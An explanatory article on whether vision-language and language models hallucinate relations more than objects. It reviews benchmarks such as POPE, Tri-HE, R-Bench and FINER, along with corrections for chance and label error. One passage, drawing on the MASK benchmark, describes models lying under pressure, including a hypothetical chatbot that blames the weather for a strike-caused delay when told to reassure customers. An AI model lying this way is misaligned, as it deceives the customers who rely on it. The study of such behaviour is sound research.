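# Are Relational Claims Harder to Keep Truthful Than Claims About Single Entities?

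## What counts as a relational claim, and what would "harder to keep truthful" mean?

Language models are programs that write text, and vision-language models also take images as input. Both sometimes make false claims. Researchers call model output a hallucination when the image, the source text or known facts do not support it. Work on image descriptions usually sorts hallucinations into objects that are not in the picture, properties an object does not have, and relations that do not hold between objects. *When Relations Break* (2026), a study of how rotated and noisy images affect these models, describes false relations as particularly challenging because a model has to capture how objects interact and where they are relative to one another, as well as recognise each object. This is plausible, but testing it requires definitions of "relational claim" and "harder", which are both less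 obvious than they seem.

### Entities, attributes and relations

An entity claim states that a single thing exists or is present, such as "there is a dog in the picture". An attribute claim describes a property of one thing, such as "the dog is brown". A relational claim describes a relation between two or more things, such as "the dog is under the bench". Events and organisations count as things too, so "the strike caused the delay" is a relational claim.

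Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a green park bench, watching a brown dog asleep under it. A red bag, smaller than the dog, stands on the bench. Consider also this invented news item: "Crane drivers at the port of Eastmere began a strike on Monday, two days after wage talks collapsed. The strike delayed a grain shipment. The harbour master called the delay minor."

Researchers often write relational claims as triples of the form (first thing, relation, second thing). The photograph gives (dog, under, bench) and (woman, watches, dog), among others. The news item gives (crane drivers, began, strike) and (strike, delayed, shipment). A scene graph records the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them.

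```
Photograph
  woman                  -- sits on -->       bench [green]
  woman                  -- watches -->       dog [brown, asleep]
  dog                    -- under -->         bench
  bag [red]              -- on -->            bench
  bag                    -- smaller than -->  dog

News item
  crane drivers          -- began -->         strike [Monday]
  strike                 -- began after -->   collapse of talks
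  strike                 -- delayed -->       shipment [grain]
  harbour master         -- called minor -->  delay
```

The arrows have a direction, and reversing one can make a true claim false. In the park, (woman, watches, dog) is true but (dog, watches, woman) is false. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), which presents a large collection of images with scene graphs, contrasts "a dog chasing a man" with "a man chasing a dog", which uses the same words. Compositional structure is how the parts of a description fit together, including which property belongs to which thing and who does what to whom. It covers more than relations. For example, "a red bench and a green bag" contains no relation and names the right objects and colours, but it gets the structure wrong because it matches the colours to the wrong objects.

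Scene graphs are incomplete. Visual Genome images have on average 21 objects and 18 recorded relationships, but 21 objects make 420 ordered pairs. A triple missing from the graph may therefore still be true of the picture. In *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024) faced this problem when they built a test from existing scene graphs. They kept only images with at least five recorded relations, had GPT-4V propose further triples, and had people check the proposals.

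Attribute and relational claims also depend on entity claims. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu et al., 2023) splits image descriptions into the smallest statements that can be true or false. An entity claim has one part, an attribute claim has two (the attribute and its entity) and a relational claim has three (the relation and its two entities). In 160 descriptions that people split by hand, 40.9% of the statements were about entities, 24.3% about relations and 23.5% about attributes; the rest concerned the image as a whole, such as its lighting. "The motorcycle is blue" is only worth checking if there is a motorcycle, but question-answering models often answered "no" when asked whether there was a motorcycle and then "yes" when asked whether it was blue. A relational claim can fail because either entity is missing or because the relation is wrong, and a fair count of errors has to allow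 for that.

### Kinds of relation

| Kind | What the claim states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where one thing is in relation to another | (dog, under, bench) |
| Action | What one thing does to another | (woman, watches, dog) |
| Comparative | How two things compare in size or another respect | (bag, smaller than, dog) |
| Temporal | Which event came first | (strike, began after, collapse of talks) |
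| Causal | What brought something about | (strike, delayed, shipment) |
| Attributive | Whom a statement, work or decision comes from | (harbour master, called minor, delay) |

*MMRel* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts about 22,500 questions on images into spatial, action and comparative relations. The other kinds matter more in text, because a photograph shows one moment and can rarely show which event came first or what caused it. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives temporal order, causality and attribution as examples of the relationships it falsifies to create test cases.

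Despite its name, an attributive relation is a relational claim, not an attribute claim. "The delay was minor" is an attribute claim, while "The harbour master called the delay minor" is an attributive relation, and it stays true even if the delay was serious. A summary that attributes the harbour master's remark to the crane drivers is false, even though the drivers and the delay are real.

Some relations take more than two participants, as in "the port sold a crane to a shipping line". Abdaljalil and colleagues allow for this by writing a claim as ⟨r; e₁, …, eₖ; a⟩, where r is the relation, the e's are any number of entities, and a holds optional details such as dates and quantities. Anyone who works with triples has to split such a claim into several triples.

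### Where the border blurs

"Paris is a capital" is a relational claim, though it has the grammar of an attribute claim, with one thing and one property. A capital is the capital of something, so the sentence is true only because (Paris, is the capital of, France) is true. "Widow", "winner" and "subsidiary" work the same way. A rough test is whether a change somewhere else could make the claim false. Nothing that happens to the bench would stop the dog from being brown, but Paris would stop being a capital if France moved its government to Lyon, even if every street in Paris stayed the same.

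Notation does not distinguish relational claims from claims about single entities, because any attribute can be written as a triple. For example, the survey *Scene Graph Generation* (2022) writes attributes as (object, is, attribute) and treats "is" as a relation that involves only one object.

Published tests draw the line between attributes and relations in different places. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, count an action as an attribute if it involves one object ("sleeping woman") and as a relation if it involves two ("man holding an apple"). They also count "door to the left of the image" as an attribute, since it places a single object. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) lists actions among the attributes, while Nie and colleagues classify "a boy eats a burger" as a relation. The measured gap between attribute errors and relation errors can therefore change just because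 claims are classified differently.

Text has the same problem. Suppose a summary of the news item wrongly says that the strike began on Tuesday. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, would call this an entity error, since their example of one is a wrong birth date. Abdaljalil and colleagues treat a date as a detail attached to the claim, and they count a wrong detail as a relation error. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, put wrong times and places in a separate class.

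"Wrong entity" and "wrong relation" can describe the same false triple. Suppose a bag is on a bench, a dog is under it, and a model writes that the bag is under the bench. An editor could correct the relation by changing "under" to "on", or correct the entity by changing "bag" to "dog". Abdaljalil and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because they start from a true sentence and know which part they altered. When a model makes its own error, there is usually no such original.

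Formal definitions move the ambiguity somewhere else. Wu and colleagues let V be the set of objects in the image and E the set of relations that occur between them. A triple (v₁, e, v₂) is then

- an object hallucination if v₁ or v₂ is not in V;
- a relation hallucination if both objects are in V but e is not in E;
- a "prediction error" if all the parts occur in the image but not in that combination.

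Under a strict reading of these rules, "the bag is under the bench" is a prediction error, because the dog is under the bench and so "under" is in E. If the dog were not in the photograph, the same false sentence would be a relation hallucination. Swapped roles raise a similar problem, because Pagnoni and colleagues class them as entity errors. "The dog watches the woman" would then count as an entity error even though both are in the picture.

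Human annotators have this difficulty too. In the work of Mishra and colleagues, they agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% of the time on its exact type. It is safest to judge the triple as a whole. A relational claim is false if the things in it exist but the stated link between them does not hold, whichever word an editor would choose to change.

### How models produce claims, and why most false ones are not lies

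A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. In a standard vision-language model, as the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it, a vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a projector converts these into the format that the language model uses. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the Qwen 2.5 VL models, the converted patches then sit in the model's context like any other token. The language model writes its answer from both the image and the text. This design does not require the model to fill in a scene graph. The model writes "dog", "under" and "bench" as successive words, and researchers extract the triples afterwards.

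False claims can arise here without any intent to deceive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models produce falsehoods when they cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, and continue to do so because most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a model cannot determine whether the talks collapsed before or after the strike began, it does better on such tests by picking one than by admitting uncertainty.

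Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. They estimate a model's belief about a fact by asking about it several times in a neutral way, then compare those answers with what the model states under pressure to mislead. If a shipping company's chatbot consistently answers neutral questions by naming a strike as the cause of a delay, but blames the weather when instructed to reassure customers, it is lying about a causal relation. A chatbot that blames the weather under all conditions because it misread the news item is wrong but not lying.

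*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) notes that people often conflate the two. The distinction matters in practice because what helps with one may not help with the other. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

Almost all the evidence on relational claims concerns errors in which a model lacks the fact, misperceives the image, or misreads the text. Researchers usually ask a model a plain question and compare its answer with a reference, which does not establish what the model believed. "Truthful" here therefore means agreeing with either world knowledge or the source at hand, which is how *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines truthfulness.

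### Three meanings of "harder"

The plainest meaning of "harder to keep truthful" is that a model's relational claims are false more often than its claims about single entities. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 14.5% of its questions about whether an object exists and on 28.5% of those about relations. The contrast with attributes is less consistent. In the same test, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated slightly more often on attributes (27.8%) than on relations (27.0%), a difference so small that drawing the line between the two categories elsewhere could reverse it. The questions also differ between groups, and one group may simply be harder.

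"Harder" can also mean that people and programs catch false relational claims less often. Suppose that 10 in every 100 claims of each kind are false, and that a checker catches nine of the false entity claims but only five of the false relational ones. Five times as many relational errors then reach the reader. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such a gap. Its detector reads a model's internal activity and flags invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. The researchers chose entities partly because incorrect claims typically contain a fabricated or misused one. But they name a core limitation of the method, which is that many errors link real entities wrongly and so contain no single hallucinated entity to detect. Another detection study, *GLSim* (2025), also concentrates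 on whether objects exist, and cites a lack of comprehensive benchmarks for attributes and relations.

The remaining meaning is that training reduces false relational claims less than it reduces false entity claims. This comparison depends on the starting rates. If training cuts false entity claims from 20 to 10 per hundred and false relational claims from 40 to 25, relational claims have improved more in points but less in proportion. Nie and colleagues offer an early hint, though from methods that don't retrain the model. They tested three that aim to curb hallucination by changing how a model picks its words. On yes-or-no questions about spatial relations in real photographs, all three scored between 50.8% and 51.5%, where guessing would give about 50%. But fine-tuning on their own relation questions clearly improved models' understanding of relations, so the near-chance scores may reflect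 what the three methods target more than any limit on what models can learn.

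## How can errors about relations and entities be compared fairly?

A relational claim fails if either of its entities is missing, which limits how often it can be true. If R(a, b) is the claim that a stands in relation R to b, then

P(R(a, b) is true) ≤ P(a and b both exist) ≤ min(P(a exists), P(b exists)).

Relational claims therefore can't be true more often than the entity claims they depend on. (There are exceptions, since a woman can look for a unicorn that doesn't exist, but they are rare in tests on images.) Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of the objects it names, independently of one another, but never wrong about how real objects are related. Its relational claims about two objects would be true 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so 19% would be false, compared with 10% of its entity claims. That difference could be mistaken for trouble with relations, even though all the errors come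 from naming the wrong objects.

A more informative quantity is the conditional relation error rate, which is the share of relational claims that are wrong among those whose entities are right. Let o be the share of triples with at least one wrong entity, and r the share in which both entities are right but the link between them is wrong. The conditional rate is then

c = r / (1 − o).

For the imaginary model, r is 0 and so c is 0.

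### A worked example

Tri-HE, which Wu and colleagues built from existing scene graphs, measures both o and r on the same answers. It has 300 photographs and 1,226 questions. GPT-4V wrote the questions to require common sense as well as the image. For example, one question is what season it could be, given what people are wearing. Three people then checked the questions and answers.

The model under test writes a free-form answer, and GPT-4 extracts triples from it. GPT-4 then judges whether each triple follows from the image's scene graph and a list of objects, without seeing the image itself. If a triple doesn't follow, GPT-4 identifies whether the error is in the first object, the second object or the relation.

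An error counts as a relation hallucination only if both objects are present, so no triple counts as both an object error and a relation error. But the published relation rate is a share of all triples, including those with an invented object. A model that invents more objects has fewer triples in which a relation error could count, and this alone can lower its relation rate.

For LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, 18.63% of triples have an object error and 22.03% a relation error. Both objects are right in the remaining 81.37%, so the relation error rate among those triples is 22.03/81.37, or about 27%. The object rate also needs correcting, because each triple has two objects that could be wrong. If each is wrong independently with probability p, then (1 − p)² = 0.8137 and p is about 10%. The corrected relation error rate is almost 3 times the corrected object error rate, compared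 with 1.2 times for the published rates.

Wu and colleagues found more relation errors than object errors in five of the seven models in their main comparison. After correction, relations have the higher error rate in all seven. LLaMA-3.2, for example, had object errors in 22.30% of triples and relation errors in 17.86%, but its corrected rates are about 12% per object and 23% for relations.

| Model | Judge | Object errors (o) | Relation errors (r) | Conditional relation error rate (c) | Error rate per object, if independent (p) |
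|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | GPT-4 | 28.32% | 25.25% | 35.2% | 15.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4 | 18.63% | 22.03% | 27.1% | 9.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | GPT-4 | 22.30% | 17.86% | 23.0% | 11.9% |
| InternLM-X2 | GPT-4 | 18.25% | 20.58% | 25.2% | 9.6% |
| InternLM-X2 | Llama-3.3 | 19.29% | 12.46% | 15.4% | 10.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | Llama-3.3 | 23.25% | 13.51% | 17.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Llama-3.3 | 26.16% | 11.83% | 16.0% | 14.1% |
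| InternVL2.5-8B | Llama-3.3 | 17.16% | 12.22% | 14.8% | 9.0% |

The last two columns are approximations because they divide one published average by another, which does not give the average conditional rate. Wu and colleagues calculate the share of bad triples in each answer, then average over the questions on each image and then over images, so an answer with two triples can count as much as one with twenty.

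It is also doubtful that errors on the two objects are independent, since a blurred photograph could make a model misread both. The error rate per object would be half of o if the model never misread both objects together, and equal to o if it always misread both or neither. For LLaVA-1.5 this gives a range of 9.3% to 18.6%, still well below 27%. For LLaMA-3.2 under the GPT-4 judge, the range is 11.2% to 22.3%, and its upper end almost reaches the relation rate of 23.0%.

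The scene graphs still have gaps, at about 19 triples per image, and c is inflated whenever the judge rejects a true relation because the graph omits it. The object rate has a different problem, because an "object" can be a whole phrase. One model's conclusion that a location was a "popular spot for socializing" counted as an object hallucination, though it is closer to a bad inference than to an invented thing.

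The choice of judge matters more than any of this. Wu and colleagues tested some models with Llama-3.3 as the judge instead of GPT-4, and the relation error rate of InternLM-X2 fell from 20.58% to 12.46% while its object error rate hardly changed. With Llama-3.3 as the judge, object errors outnumber relation errors in all four models. The corrected rates are still higher for relations, but for Qwen2.5-VL the gap is only two percentage points, and a modest tendency for object errors to occur together would close it.

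Human ratings don't show which judge is right. People scored whole answers about 20 images on a five-point scale, and the correlation between their scores and GPT-4's triple-level results ranged from 0.43 for MiniGPT-4 to 0.81 for the original LLaVA. For LLaVA-1.5, it was 0.63 with GPT-4 as the judge and 0.53 with Llama-3.3. These correlations support GPT-4 as a judge of how much an answer hallucinates overall, but they don't show whether it correctly identifies which part of a triple is wrong. A comparison of object and relation errors depends on that identification.

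Wu and colleagues also ranked pairs of objects by how often each model mentioned them together. Relation errors fell in all six models on the most frequent fifth of pairs, for example from 22.03% to 18.44% in LLaVA-1.5. Familiarity can therefore bias a comparison, since a test of relations may contain unfamiliar pairs even when every object is familiar.

### Hard and easy false claims

Many tests use yes-or-no questions instead of free answers. The best known for objects is POPE, which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) presented in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Its questions have the form "Is there a chair in the image?". The main version uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. For each photograph there are three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. Li and colleagues chose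 the absent objects in three ways:

- in the random setting, they drew them at random from the absent objects;
- in the popular setting, they took the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection;
- in the adversarial setting, they took the absent objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph, such as a mouse when there is a laptop and a keyboard.

The accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, fell from 88.7% in the random setting to 81.4% in the popular one and 74.4% in the adversarial one, although only the absent objects differed between settings.

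The effect persists in newer models. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reports that InternVL2.5-8B wrongly answered "yes" to 48 of 1,500 questions about absent objects in the random setting (3.2%) and to 346 of 1,500 in the adversarial setting (23.1%), with the same photographs and wording. Comparing random false objects with carefully chosen false relations could therefore produce a large gap even if relations were no harder, and comparing carefully chosen false objects with random false relations could hide a real gap.

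The adversarial rule can also apply to relations. If a photograph shows a man leading a horse, "the man is riding the horse" is a hard false claim because riding is a common relation between men and horses, while "the man is wearing the horse" is an easy one.

*The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) uses similar rules to create errors in different kinds of claim. Its 200,000 items are split evenly between objects, attributes and relations, and each comes with false documents that differ from a true one only in the answer. The false documents replace an object with another from the same category, a colour with a similar colour, and a relation with its opposite where possible, such as "on" with "under". This is fairer than most designs, but there is still no common scale for similarity across the three kinds of claim. Mistaking a horse for a zebra may be easier or harder than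 mistaking "on" for "under", and finding out would require measurement.

### Chance level and a bias towards "yes"

Basavaraj and Chandel's multiple-choice questions have five options, except those about left and right, which have two. Guessing gives 20% on the first group and 50% on the second. A common correction is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

After correction for guessing, an accuracy of 60% becomes 0.5 with five options but only 0.2 with two. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options, which is rarely quite true, so giving both kinds of claim the same number of options is better. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HumanVQA*, which compares people and models on 960 questions from ten sets, including one on existence and one on relations. They cut every question to two options. When they restored the original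 options on 192 questions from sets that had offered more than two, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26.

Yes-or-no questions all have a chance level of 50%, but a bias towards one answer can distort the result. Three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested answered "yes" to between 95% and 100% of the questions. They recognised nearly every object that was present but also accepted nearly every object that was absent, so their accuracy was close to 50%. Newer models are closer to balanced. Neuhaus and Hein report that InternVL2.5-8B answered "yes" 57.6% of the time in the adversarial setting, where "yes" was correct for half of the questions.

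Suppose a model accepts 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones, whether they are about objects or relations. If the right answer is "no" for half of the object questions, its accuracy on them is 82.5%. If the right answer is "no" for three quarters of the relation questions, its accuracy on those is 76.3%. The six-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions. Reporting the error rates on true and false claims separately removes this problem.

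Models can also be biased towards a particular word. A model that always chooses "on" over "under" will do well on a test where "on" is usually the correct answer. Basavaraj and Chandel measured this bias with pairs of items. In one item, the image shows A and a document wrongly claims B. In the other, the image shows B and the document wrongly claims A. A model that gives the same answer to both items is following neither the image nor the document consistently. The four models did this on 28% to 41% of pairs.

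In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten models of the same type as CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image but writes no text. In one test, the model chooses whether a photograph or its flipped copy better fits a caption. When the caption correctly described a vertical relation in the original photograph, one CLIP model chose the original 68.9% of the time. When the caption stated the opposite relation, it chose the original 66.0% of the time. Almost all of its apparent success came from a preference for unflipped photographs, so Mostajabdaveh and Zhou count only the difference between the two results.

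### Length

Longer answers give a model more chances to be wrong. In work leading up to POPE, Li and colleagues measured the share of objects mentioned in a caption that were not in the image. For LLaVA, it was 10.5% with the instruction "Generate a short caption of the image" and 18.8% with "Provide a brief description of the given image". The second instruction produced captions about 40% longer, and the proportion of captions with at least one invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A comparison of relation and entity errors should therefore take both from the same answers, as Tri-HE does, or at least from answers of similar length.

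Yes-or-no questions are hard to compare fairly when they differ in length. "Is the dog under the bench?" is longer than "Is there a dog?" and mentions two objects instead of one. If models do worse on it, the second object could be the reason. "Are there a dog and a bench?" would be a better control because it mentions both objects without saying how they are related. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou use a similar control by reporting, next to every result on left and right, how well the same model identifies the objects.

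### Vague words and unreliable labels

People can disagree about whether a dog is "near" a bench, or whether a woman is "watching" the dog or only facing it. Entity claims have unclear cases too. When Neuhaus and Hein relabelled POPE, they found that 13.8% of the questions with the answer "yes" were ambiguous, for instance because it was unclear whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Another 9.3% had the wrong answer, for instance because a scooter was labelled "motorcycle". Of the questions with the answer "no", 4.3% were ambiguous and 1.7% had the wrong answer.

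Wrong labels can make an equally good model look worse on one kind of claim. If a model is truly wrong on a share e of yes-or-no questions, and a share ε of the labels are wrong independently of the model's errors, the measured error rate is

e(1 − ε) + (1 − e)ε.

A model with a true error rate of 5% on both kinds of claim would have a measured error rate of 6.8% if 2% of the labels were wrong and 14% if 10% were. A model's mistakes can also match mistakes in the labels, in which case they are counted as correct. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, the rate at which InternVL2.5-8B accepted absent objects in the random setting rose from 3.2% to 6.3%. The model had accepted many objects that were wrongly labeled as present. In the adversarial setting, where more of the objects labeled absent were actually present, the rate fell from 23.1% to 20.2%.

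Relational claims need extra care because each refers to two things and often depends on a point of view. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou defined "left" and "right" from the viewer's perspective, to avoid confusion with a chair's own left side. When they looked at the photographs for a large search test, they found that a figure only 32 pixels in size had counted as "a person to the left of a bus", and that "the chair" could mean any of several chairs. Stricter rules cut the main set of left-right items from 12,248 to 6,761. The excluded items gave scores three to five points lower.

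Human scores can show whether relation questions are simply harder for anyone. In SugarCrepe, a test of choosing the true caption over a false one, people scored 100% when the false caption had a different object and 97% when it had a different relation. One of the smaller CLIP models scored 90.9% and 69.2%. The three-point drop for people is too small to explain the model's drop of about 22 points. But human scores depend on how people view the images. In the study by Kang and colleagues, people were right 66.9% of the time when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 101 papers that introduced image tests, 52 reported no human score and only one reported a time limit for its human participants.

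### Tests that models can pass without the image

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) created *SugarCrepe* because earlier tests had a serious flaw. Those tests made false captions by automatically swapping or replacing words, which produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse", from the test ARO. *SugarCrepe* tried two programs that score a sentence without receiving the image, one for plausibility and the other for grammar. Such programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks.

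For their own test, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible false captions, then checked by hand that each one misdescribed its image. To balance the set, they calculated how much more plausible and how much more grammatical the true caption in each pair was than the false one, and kept equal numbers of pairs with opposite differences. The two programs scored almost exactly 50% on the balanced set.

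This removed two shortcuts but left others. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 tests and trained a model on captions alone, with no images. The comparison with CLIP shows that the shortcuts affect objects and relations differently:

| Test and type of false caption | Captions-only model | CLIP, with the image |
|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, replaced object | 58.2% | 90.9% |
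| SugarCrepe, replaced relation | 74.2% | 69.2% |
| VL-CheckList, object | 73.1% | 82.8% |
| VL-CheckList, relation | 88.1% | 64.1% |

In both tests, a model that can't see the image finds relation items easier than object items. This is probably because a sentence usually stays plausible when "wall" is replaced with "bench", while only a few relations are natural between two given objects. Guessing by plausibility can't explain CLIP's low scores on relations, since it should have raised them. It matters more for vision-language models that contain a large language model and can judge plausibility well. A high relation score from one of these models may be weak evidence that it read the relation from the image.

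Other items in SugarCrepe have the opposite bias. Some false captions add an object or an attribute to the true caption, but none add a relation. A language model's log-probability for a caption is the sum of one term per token, and no term is above zero, so extra words usually lower the total. Using this total and no image, LLaMA2-13B chose the right caption for 92.0% of the items with an added object. Comparing the average for all object items with the average for relation items therefore gives objects an unfair advantage.

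Filtering out items that one program can solve can leave items that other programs solve. Udandarao and colleagues found that the grammar program used to balance SugarCrepe averaged 52.7% on it, while two closely related programs averaged 67.8% and 68.5%, and a different language model averaged 79.5%. They recommend drawing true and false captions from the same source, using several false captions per image, and requiring a model to match two captions to two images at once. Matching pairs is especially useful for testing relations. If the second image shows the same objects in the opposite arrangement, each caption is true of one image and false of the other, so a caption's plausibility doesn't help the model match it to the right image.

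The problem also affects tests that don't involve captions. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. It attributes these results to questions worded so that only one answer makes sense and questions that can be answered from general knowledge. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, gave the right answer without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions.

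Such counts also need a baseline for chance. If five models guess independently on a question with two options, the chance that at least one is right is 97%. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) corrects for chance on MMStar, a test whose makers had already removed questions that models could answer without the image. Models were exactly as accurate without the image as with it on 20.2% of the remaining questions, but we would expect 17.0% from coincidence. None of these three audits separates entity claims from relational ones, so a comparison of the two needs its own scores without the image.

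### What a fair test holds equal

Between its entity claims and its relational claims, a fair test keeps the following the same:

- the images or source texts, and as far as possible how familiar the objects and pairs of objects are;
- the rule for choosing false claims;
- the number of options and the share of questions with the answer "yes";
- the length of questions and answers, and the number of things each question mentions;
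- how far people agree on the answers, under the same viewing conditions;
- the score that a model can reach without the image.

It also counts a relation error only when the model has both entities right.

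## Do models that read images make more errors about relations than about objects?

Most vision-language models released up to 2024 made more errors about relations than about objects. The gap is smaller in some later models, and Gemini-2.5-Flash shows no gap on one test. Strong models still show a gap when the context makes a false relation look likely, or when they must process many images at once.

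### Early results

*Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind Tri-HE) introduced R-Bench, a set of yes-or-no questions about relations in photographs. The photographs come from nocaps, which developers use mainly for testing, so the models were unlikely to have trained on them. A language model wrote the questions from human captions, and the researchers spent about two weeks removing faulty ones. For comparison, they wrote two POPE-style object questions about the same collection for each relation question, and averaged the results over POPE's random, popular and adversarial settings.

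| Model | Accuracy, objects | Accuracy, relations | False object claims accepted | False relational claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.3% | 71.2% | 41% | 54% |
| InstructBLIP | 78.8% | 69.3% | 39% | 58% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.1% | 73.7% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen-VL | 86.6% | 79.2% | 6% | 27% |

Accuracy was between 3 and 10 points lower for relations than for objects. The last two columns are approximate, calculated from each model's accuracy and the share of true claims it accepted, since the right answer was "yes" for half of the questions. The first three models accepted at least 91% of true claims of either kind, so almost all of their drop comes from accepting more false claims. Qwen-VL also accepted more true claims about relations (85%) than about objects (79%), so part of its change is a general shift towards answering "yes".

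Some of the false relational claims in R-Bench can be rejected without judging the relation. The language model wrote them using triples from other captions that share two of their three parts with a triple in the photograph. If a man is riding a bicycle, the false claim could be that he is walking the bicycle or that he is riding a motorcycle. A model can reject the second claim just by detecting that there is no motorcycle. Wu, Ji and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 could easily distinguish a bicycle from a motorcycle but had difficulty distinguishing riding a bicycle from walking one. R-Bench may therefore understate how much harder the purely relational questions are.

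Another 3,768 questions ask about a pair of objects marked with coloured boxes or overlays, for example whether the man in the red box is riding the horse in the green box. The models answered 52% to 60% of these correctly, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 69% to 80% of unmarked questions about the same photographs. The drop suggests that models fail to understand relations when a question is specific, but the marks may have caused part of it. When the researchers asked the models to name the object in a box, the answer matched the label 71% to 76% of the time. If errors on the two objects were independent, a model would identify both in only 50% to 58% of pairs. These estimates are too low, because the naming test counted "bike" as wrong when the label was "bicycle", but nobody knows by how much.

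*FIHA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generated questions automatically from the captions of everyday photographs. GPT-4V correctly answered 90.8% of the questions about objects, 83.6% of those about attributes and 66.2% of those about relations. One scoring rule makes this gap look larger than it is. If a model wrongly answers whether an object exists, FIHA also counts all its answers about that object's attributes and relations as wrong. A conditional relation error rate would leave those answers out. The rule lowered GPT-4V's overall accuracy by 6.0 points, entirely through questions about attributes and relations.

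Scores also depend on how many questions have "yes" as the right answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 27.9% on attributes, far below the 50% that guessing would give. A model that favours "yes" can score this low when the right answer to most questions is "no". FIHA's recall figures appear to give true and false claims equal weight. On that measure, GPT-4V scores 89.8% on objects and 73.2% on relations, a gap of 17 points instead of 25.

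Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared POPE with QA-VisualGenome, their set of yes-or-no questions about attributes and relations. The version of LLaVA with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 85% to 87% on objects and 67.6% on relations. The version with 13 billion scored 84% to 91% on objects and 56.4% on relations. However, the two tests use different photographs. The researchers also created the false claims in QA-VisualGenome by choosing an attribute or relation at random. Some claims labeled false may therefore be true, since Visual Genome's scene graphs omit many true relations.

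An experiment by Jing and colleagues suggests that poor visual perception is only part of the problem, since a small model can get a relation wrong even when it is given the answer in text. They gave the language model inside LLaVA a written list of the objects, attributes and relations in the scene instead of the photograph. The 7B model answered nearly all of the object questions correctly but only 63.2% of the relation questions, no better than with the photograph. The 13B model answered 84.3% of the relation questions correctly.

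### The FINER benchmarks

Xiao, Kim and colleagues, in *FINER*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, give a better-matched comparison. They start from the scene graph of an image and build their questions in four steps:

1. A language model writes four false alternatives for each object, attribute and relation.
2. A large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, looks at the image and tries to pick the true phrase from the five. If it fails, one of the "false" phrases may be true or ambiguous, and the language model writes new ones.
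3. A template combines several objects, several attributes of one object, or several relations of one object into a question.
4. A second version of the question replaces one of these elements with a false alternative.

One image shows a boy kicking a football. The false version of the question asks whether you can see the boy on the playing field who is hiding behind the football. One answer option is yes. The other four are no, each with a different correction: he is waiting for the football, painting it, kicking it or hugging it. The model has to reject the false claim and choose the right correction.

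A model gets credit only if it answers both the true and the false version correctly. Each version has five options, so guessing succeeds 4% of the time (1/5 × 1/5). A model that always says "yes" or always says "no" scores zero. Both objects in a false relational claim are in the image, so a missing object can't be what makes the claim false.

One set of questions, FINER-CompreCap, uses scene graphs that people made for photographs from MSCOCO. The other, FINER-DOCCI, uses scene graphs that Gemini-2.0-Flash extracted from long descriptions people wrote of other photographs.

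| Model | CompreCap: objects | attributes | relations | DOCCI: objects | attributes | relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.2% | 62.5% | 30.1% | 48.7% | 47.5% | 36.7% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 75.0% | 72.5% | 49.8% | 58.1% | 54.3% | 41.8% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 74.5% | 68.1% | 47.0% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 41.4% |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 77.8% | 78.1% | 66.8% | 62.3% | 64.8% | 54.2% |
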